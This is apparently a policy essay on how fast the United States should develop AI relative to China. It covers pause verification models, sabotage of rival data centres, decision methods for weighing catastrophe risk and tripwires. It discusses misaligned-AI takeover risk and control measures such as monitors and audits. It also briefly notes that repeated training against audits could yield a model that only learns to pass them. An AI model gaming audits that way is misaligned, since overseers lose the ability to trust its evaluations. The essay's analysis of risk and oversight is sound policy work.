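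Stopping people from training a model is much easier than stopping them from using it. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Its developer could delete it, but could not prove to another country that no copies remained. Barnett therefore considers creating a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He says the same of publishing one and of progress in training methods. By contrast, a government that refuses inspections can allow them later.

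The point of no return may go unrecognised when it comes, so Barnett wants governments to prepare early, and argues that the preparations would be a fairly small burden. That is plausible for keeping records of chips, but less so for limiting research on better methods, which would directly slow the companies' work.

Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is also a problem. It includes any model that can substantially help to build a directly harmful one, but Barnett assumes that no existing model meets it. Anthropic and OpenAI were already using AI for much of their research in 2026. If that counts as substantial help, some existing models already meet the definition, and an agreement would have to cover their use as well as the training of new models.

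### The clock on a pause

Even with good inspectors, a pause may get harder to maintain the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower's monthly progress is

own research + δ × gap

The second term stands for knowledge that spreads from the leader, and δ is about 11% a month. At first this term accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. It would need less than eight at its initial speed, but it slows down because there is less left to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. A country that pauses alone therefore stays ahead for about twice as long as its six-month lead suggests. This extra time would be shorter if Chinese laboratories relied more on their own ideas than Gan assumes.

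A country that slows down alone can still make the world less safe. Gan modeled two domestic rules for the leader while the follower kept racing: a ceiling on monthly risk, and a delay before new models can be used in research, similar to the waiting period Amodei wants. Each rule made a catastrophe caused by the leader less likely but raised the total risk. These rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most powerful, so the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. Gan also assumes that the follower learns only half as much from each month of safety research. Rules that reserve some compute for other purposes spread the delay more evenly. This is a good argument for choosing domestic rules with China in mind, but it depends on China racing at full speed and being less careful.

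If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and safety research can continue. But the number of chips keeps growing, so a follower that cheats can catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. In the model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but one that cheated after two years would need only 5.7 months.

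Inspectors then have less time to catch it. If they have a steady monthly rate m of discovering a breach, the chance that they do so within w months is

1 − exp(−m × w)

For a 75% chance, m must be 0.12 if they have 12 months and 0.23 if they have six. Half the time requires twice as much inspection. In Gan's example, inspection becomes too expensive to be worthwhile once a cheater could catch up in less than 6.9 months. How soon that happens depends on the terms:

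| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not possible from the start |

Safety research helps by making the pause more valuable and cheating less attractive. All of these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's imagined US–China deal, though combining several improvements would extend them further.

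The closer the follower is to the leader in compute, the faster it can catch up. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The American advantage in chips therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce, even though the export controls that protect that advantage make China less willing to sign one.

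The dates depend on assumed values for winning, losing and inspecting, and on the assumption that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, so they are not forecasts. If that time also shrinks, cooperation ends sooner. Even while cooperation is possible, both sides might race instead, as in a stag hunt. But the basic mechanism is convincing. One remedy would be to limit the installation of new chips during a pause, which would directly delay the point at which cooperation ends. This would be expensive, because those chips would serve customers as well as researchers.

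### Sabotage instead of trust

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to hold a rival back in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with secret cyberattacks on training and, if necessary, going as far as bombing data centres. Expecting this would deter each country from trying.

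Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of attack already exists and want to make it more stable. They say governments should explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake. Katzke and Futerman treat a Chinese attack as one of the main dangers of racing, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want the prospect of an attack to prevent the race.

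Sabotage raises P in the earlier formula. If a cheater stood to lose 90 rather than 10, a 25% chance of discovery would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. The threat of sabotage could therefore make up for weak inspections, or back up an agreement both sides had signed.

It still depends on seeing what the rival is doing. A breakthrough in AI research is harder to detect than a missile launch because it may look like routine data-centre work. A government might attack a harmless commercial project or realise too late that it should have attacked. The threshold for attacking is also vague, since each better model brings a country a little closer to dominance and none clearly crosses a line.

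Sabotage may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. A laboratory can keep copies of its models in several places and start again. Bombing its data centres would do more damage, but it would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

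The threat also gives both countries a reason to scatter and hide their chips, which would make an agreement much harder to check. Inspectors need to know where the data centres are, but an attacker could use the same information to choose targets.

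## Ways to decide how much speed to give up

A government that cannot count on an agreement with China still has to decide how long its own developers should wait. They may lose control of AI if they wait too little, or let China take the lead if they wait too long. Nobody knows how likely either outcome is, but several methods can show which disagreements matter most and which choices make sense under different guesses. Each method can also produce an extreme answer if someone picks the inputs to get it.

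### Comparing expected losses

The simplest method puts both dangers on one scale, where a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, q the chance that the rival leads if there is none, and v the harm of that lead as a share of the harm of a catastrophe. The expected loss is

p + (1 − p) × q × v

Suppose a delay would lower p from 20% to 17% but raise q from 10% to 20%. The expected loss is 0.20 + 0.08v without the delay and 0.17 + 0.166v with it. The delay is therefore better if v is below

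0.03 / 0.086 = 0.35

Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a third as bad as a catastrophe should narrowly accept this delay. Someone who thinks it would be half as bad should refuse. The numbers are only examples, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Change to the example | The delay is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| The delay lowers p only to 19% | 0.12 |
| The delay lowers p to 10% | 1.0 |
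| The delay raises q only to 12% | 1.5 |
| The delay raises q to 50% | 0.09 |
| The delay lowers p from 2% to 1.7% | 0.03 |

Estimates of p differ widely. The AI Futures Project puts the risk of a full-speed takeoff at 75%, while Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. But the decision depends more on how far a delay would lower p than on p itself. Two people who both put the danger at 20% can disagree about a delay if only one of them expects researchers to learn much from it.

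Disagreements about q are mostly about China's speed. Parrack thinks pacing would hardly raise q because the United States has so much more compute. AI Futures Project puts the present lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would have less to copy. Leavy, who called Amodei's plan a gift to China, would presumably expect pacing to raise q much more.

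The value of v is partly a moral judgement. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes President Trump telling reporters in July that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." On that view v is high. Anthropic also has reason to set v high because it considers the Chinese Communist Party the regime most able to use AI to make authoritarian rule permanent. Someone who expects the winner to gain only a temporary commercial lead would put v close to zero.

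Polls give some idea of how the public weighs speed against safety. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked voters directly about China. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing, and 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The institute campaigns for caution, which may have influenced its wording. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026, and neither asked how much delay people would accept.

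In the formula, the danger is the same whoever leads, so it overstates the case for delay if the rival is less careful. Suppose an American lead carries a 20% risk of catastrophe without the delay and 17% with it, while a Chinese lead carries 30% either way. The delay then lowers the total risk only from 21% to 19.6%, and it is better than not delaying only if v is below 0.20.

An analyst can get almost any answer by choosing what to count. If the analyst counts the loss of all future generations in a catastrophe, but only the harm to people alive today in a dictatorship, v is tiny and even a very long delay looks acceptable. If the analyst assumes that a Chinese lead means permanent tyranny, v may be 1 or more, and the analyst will reject most delays. A fair comparison has to use the same time span for both harms.

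### Counting the people who die while waiting

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI, which the formula leaves out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes those benefits central. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

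Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligence they would have 1,400, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk x of killing everyone lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%.

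That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each year of life 3% less for every year they had to wait for it, the limit would be 44% even with the longer lifespan. The calculation also uses only the average, so it would justify killing 97 of every 100 people today to let the other three live 1,400 years each, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Few people would accept that trade. Bostrom also considers only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work.

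Bostrom's approach is much more favorable to short delays than you might expect from the 97% figure. On his basic assumptions, launching at a 20% risk gives people 1,120 more years of life on average. If they wait six months and the risk falls to 17%, the average rises to 1,148 years, even counting those who die during the wait. On these assumptions, a six-month wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one percentage point.

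How long to wait depends on how fast researchers make AI safer. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate. Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and slower progress after about a year. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to develop AGI quickly and pause before deploying it widely.

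Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent. The paper does recommend a pause, but a country that raced to AGI might no longer have enough of a lead to pause. A government that had justified years of haste by the need to win would also find it hard to stop at the last moment. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing and that a badly designed pause can backfire. It could, for example, come so early that people conclude it was pointless, or push AI work into secret military projects.

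### When nobody knows the probabilities

A government that does not trust any estimate of p or q can use minimax regret. For each possible state of the world, it works out how much worse each choice would be than the best one. That difference is the regret, and the government picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose it considers three policies and two states of the world, with these losses:

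| | Danger low, rival close | Danger high, rival far | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| Pacing | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Stopping | 50 | 10 | 45 |

If the danger is low and the rival is close, racing is the best policy, pacing loses 15 more than racing, and stopping loses 45 more. If the danger is high and the rival is far behind, stopping is best, pacing loses 15 more than stopping, and racing loses 50 more. Pacing is therefore the best choice, because it limits the extra loss to 15 in either case, while stopping could lose 45 more than the best policy and racing 50 more. Pacing also minimises expected loss if the chance of high danger is between 30% and 67%.

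But pacing can lose even though it is the middle option. If a close rival would quickly overtake anyone who slowed down, the losses in the first state might be 60 for pacing and 70 for stopping. The largest regrets would then be 50 for racing, 55 for pacing and 65 for stopping, so racing would win.

Adding a policy that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose an analyst adds a permanent ban to this second version, with a loss of 90 if the danger is low and 0 if it is high. The lowest available loss under high danger falls from 10 to 0, which raises racing's largest regret to 60. Pacing now wins with a largest regret of 55, while the ban's is 85. Yet with these losses, pacing would not minimise expected loss at any probability of high danger.

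Anyone using this method should therefore list only policies that a government might adopt, and check whether removing one changes the answer. They should choose the states just as carefully, because one extreme scenario can decide the result however unlikely it is. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five futures for testing their plans, a more varied starting point than two invented states. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with the Oxford philosopher, lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact as a mistake. This is a fair warning when there is good evidence about the probabilities, because minimax regret ignores that evidence.

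### The most safety per month

A country with only a few months to spare should first spend them where they buy the most safety. To compare measures, divide the fall in p by the months of lead that each measure uses up. For example:

| Measure | Fall in p, in percentage points | Months lost | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running monitors that a company already owns | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| An outside test before the company uses a model internally | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
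| A six-month hold on a model | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

The expected-loss formula gives a minimum for this ratio. In the original example, six months of delay add 0.086v to the harm from a rival's lead. If v is 0.25, that equals 2.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk, or about 0.36 points per month, and all three measures are above this minimum. If v is 0.5, the minimum is about 0.72 points per month, and the six-month hold no longer meets it. Gan's value of a month is a similar ratio, but for one further month of delay.

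Some safety measures don't slow AI development. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the two countries could cooperate to contain cyber incidents caused by AI without trusting each other, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Protecting model weights can add months to the lead over China. There is little reason to delay such measures while people argue about a pause.

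The ranking puts a measure that causes no delay at the top even if it achieves almost nothing, so a company could fill its safety programme with paperwork. A government that wants only measures with little delay could also stop after the first few and never consider whether a slower one was worth having. The measures also overlap. If monitors and outside tests had already lowered p from 20% to 18%, a hold might lower it only to 17%, and its ratio would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17.

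### Deciding in advance what would change the pace

A developer or government can set a tripwire by agreeing in advance that certain evidence will make it slow down or speed up. It then doesn't have to choose a fixed delay before it knows how dangerous a model is. Agreeing in advance also makes it harder to explain away a warning once money and prestige are at stake.

Bostrom's paper shows how test results could guide the decision of when to launch. In one of his models, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so it averages 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. After one test, the average risk falls to about 20% if the system passes and rises to 80% if it fails. Three passes in a row lower the average to about 9%, even without any safety work between tests. A developer using these results would launch sooner than planned if the system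 kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing. But the tests are poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one, so a few passes would not justify much confidence.

Anthropic describes a related procedure on its Alignment Science Blog, in which developers audit a model at several points during training. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, undo part of the training and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why the problem seems so hard. Repeated attempts could produce a model that has only learned to pass the audits, so the developers would also need some tests that they had not used to guide training.

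Governments need triggers for speeding up as well as for slowing down. The AI Futures Project is confident that serious pacing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030. If China were about to become dominant, the project's members would let American companies speed up again.

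Both conditions need more precise definitions. No company is likely to announce that it would rather fire its engineers, and officials could argue for months about whether Chinese dominance was imminent. A better tripwire would specify a test, a threshold and the person who has to act. Otherwise people can overlook a warning, as OpenAI did with its agents' message board.

The wording of a pause rule can also hide an extreme policy. A company that must pause only after an AI has caused mass deaths will in practice race, while a pause becomes permanent if the company must first have proof that its next model can never cause harm before it may resume.

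### Plans for different amounts of political will

The right policy for a government also depends on what its public, companies and rivals will support. In 2025, Redwood Research sorted plans for reducing the risk of misaligned AI by how much political will each would need, labelling them A to D. *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a "Plan A" and sketches alternatives, which the Japanese company Timewell summarises in a column.

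| Plan | What happens | Who would have to support it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a slowdown and check each other | Both governments |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI development | An American government willing to risk a conflict |
| C | The leader spends part of its lead on safety | The leading company, or the American government |
| D | Companies race at full speed | Nobody beyond the people already racing |
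| S | Development halts indefinitely | Governments willing to give up the benefits for a long time |

*AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries declare their chips and pause all new training. After long negotiations, they resume training under common rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms.

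Under the plan Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would continue by jointly controlling the supply of new chips and putting nearly all existing ones in data centres that both could inspect. They would cap the ability of AI models and raise the cap at the same time in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AIs matched the best human experts, and use those AIs, confined to secure data centres, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

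Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than that. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on a few hidden machines. The authors also estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips. A secret project using those chips would eventually gain a decisive advantage, though it would take more than a decade.

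The plan also tries to prevent a sudden race if the deal collapses. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so each country would be able to destroy the other's new ones. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, mentions remote kill switches and data centres in third countries as ways to do this. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's chips without attacking its territory.

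China has a reason to accept the agreement, since it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The United States might refuse for the same reason. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, points out that publishing all AI research would give away American companies' very valuable secrets and much of the country's lead. The author expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement mainly gives each side information and still leaves their leaders to settle disputes by bargaining and threats.

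Its authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. A government therefore needs to prepare for less favourable conditions too. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% with it and 60% without it. Raising the chance of Plan A to 15% would lower the overall risk by 2.25 percentage points. A precaution that reduced the risk without Plan A from 60% to 57% would lower the overall risk by 2.7 points. Diplomacy could achieve more if it succeeded, but modest domestic measures may be worth just as much effort.

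Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. The AI Futures Project's preferred domestic system relies on safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, and an independent party reviews it. Safety cases are common in nuclear power.

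Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum. The fall in risk from 75% to 40% that Gan used is for this regime. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could adopt it and stay ahead of China. With three leading companies, the limit would allow each an average risk of roughly 1% a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

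A monthly limit does not cap the total risk, however. Three companies that each run a 1% monthly risk have a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months and 59% over 30 months. If the rules made the dangerous period longer, the limit would have to be stricter to keep the total at 40%. The assessors would also face pressure from companies, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. Limits on how companies use their compute are cruder but harder to abuse.

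Plan C doesn't settle when to use a short lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests accepting some risk of losing control early on, so that more time is left for when people hand safety work over to AI. The extra months might matter most at that point, but a company that saves its whole lead may lose it before then.

Some people want to wait much longer than Plan A allows. In a discussion of the scenario, AI Futures Project members call Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. One commenter would instead make it a crime to spread new AI methods, because regulating large data centres does not stop someone from discovering how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Semafor reports that accelerationists, by contrast, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

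Sorting plans by the political will they need can lead people to pursue only the plan that fits their guess about politics. A government that assumes China will never cooperate will not make an offer that China might have accepted, and a campaigner who believes a worldwide halt is possible may neglect precautions that companies would accept now.

### Developing defences first

A government can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, an approach now known as differential technological development. For AI, this means putting more people, money and compute into security, monitoring and alignment. It reduces danger without necessarily slowing all AI progress.

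The timing of safety work matters as much as the amount. Suppose a new model can find serious software flaws, and rivals will have a similar model in three months. If defenders need five months to repair the flaws, attackers will have two months to exploit them. Giving defenders the model two months before its general release closes that gap only if rivals do not get theirs sooner as a result. Anthropic used this approach when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners.

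Safety and capability are hard to separate in AI research because the same methods often serve both. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests reserving some compute for safety research that companies have to publish. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for the work alone but share the results with its competitors. The reserve would start at about 5% of a company's compute and might later rise to 25%.

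Publishing everything would discourage companies from using their best methods in safety experiments, so the proposal allows some exceptions. A company can call almost any project defensive, since faster software development helps defenders too. Conversely, someone who wants a complete halt can reject every safety project that might help someone build a better model. A more useful test is whether a project protects people before it gives attackers or competitors a similar ability.

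### A six-month hold

Suppose an American company has finished a model that would greatly speed up its AI research, and is considering waiting six months before using it there. The AI Futures Project has proposed a broader rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

If the six-month hold would lower p from 20% to 17% and raise q from 10% to 20%, it is worthwhile when v is below 0.35. But the early months may be more useful than the later ones, because researchers may learn most at the start, while a rival gets more chance to overtake as time passes. Suppose the first two months would lower p to 18% and raise q only to 12%. Those two months would reduce the expected loss even if a Chinese lead would be as bad as a catastrophe. The other four months would then lower p by only one more point and raise q from 12%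 to 20%, so they are worthwhile only if v is below about 0.15.

Under Bostrom's basic assumptions, which ignore China, the full hold is clearly worthwhile. Minimax regret favours it if the rival is too far behind to overtake within six months. If the American lead is only three months, the loss from waiting could be large enough to make racing the better choice, though a two-month hold would be less risky. The company should begin with monitoring and security, which add more safety per month, and then estimate how much more the hold would add.

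Political will matters too, since a company that was the only one to hold back its model could lose its place to American rivals. During the hold, the company's staff could still use the model to find software flaws and study how to control the model.

A sensible hold would therefore start with two months. The company would extend it if outside tests found serious problems, or shorten it if a rival came close to using a similar model. All the methods can support this choice unless the first two months teach researchers very little or the rival has almost caught up. They disagree about the remaining four months, because the case for those months depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be and how soon China could take the lead.
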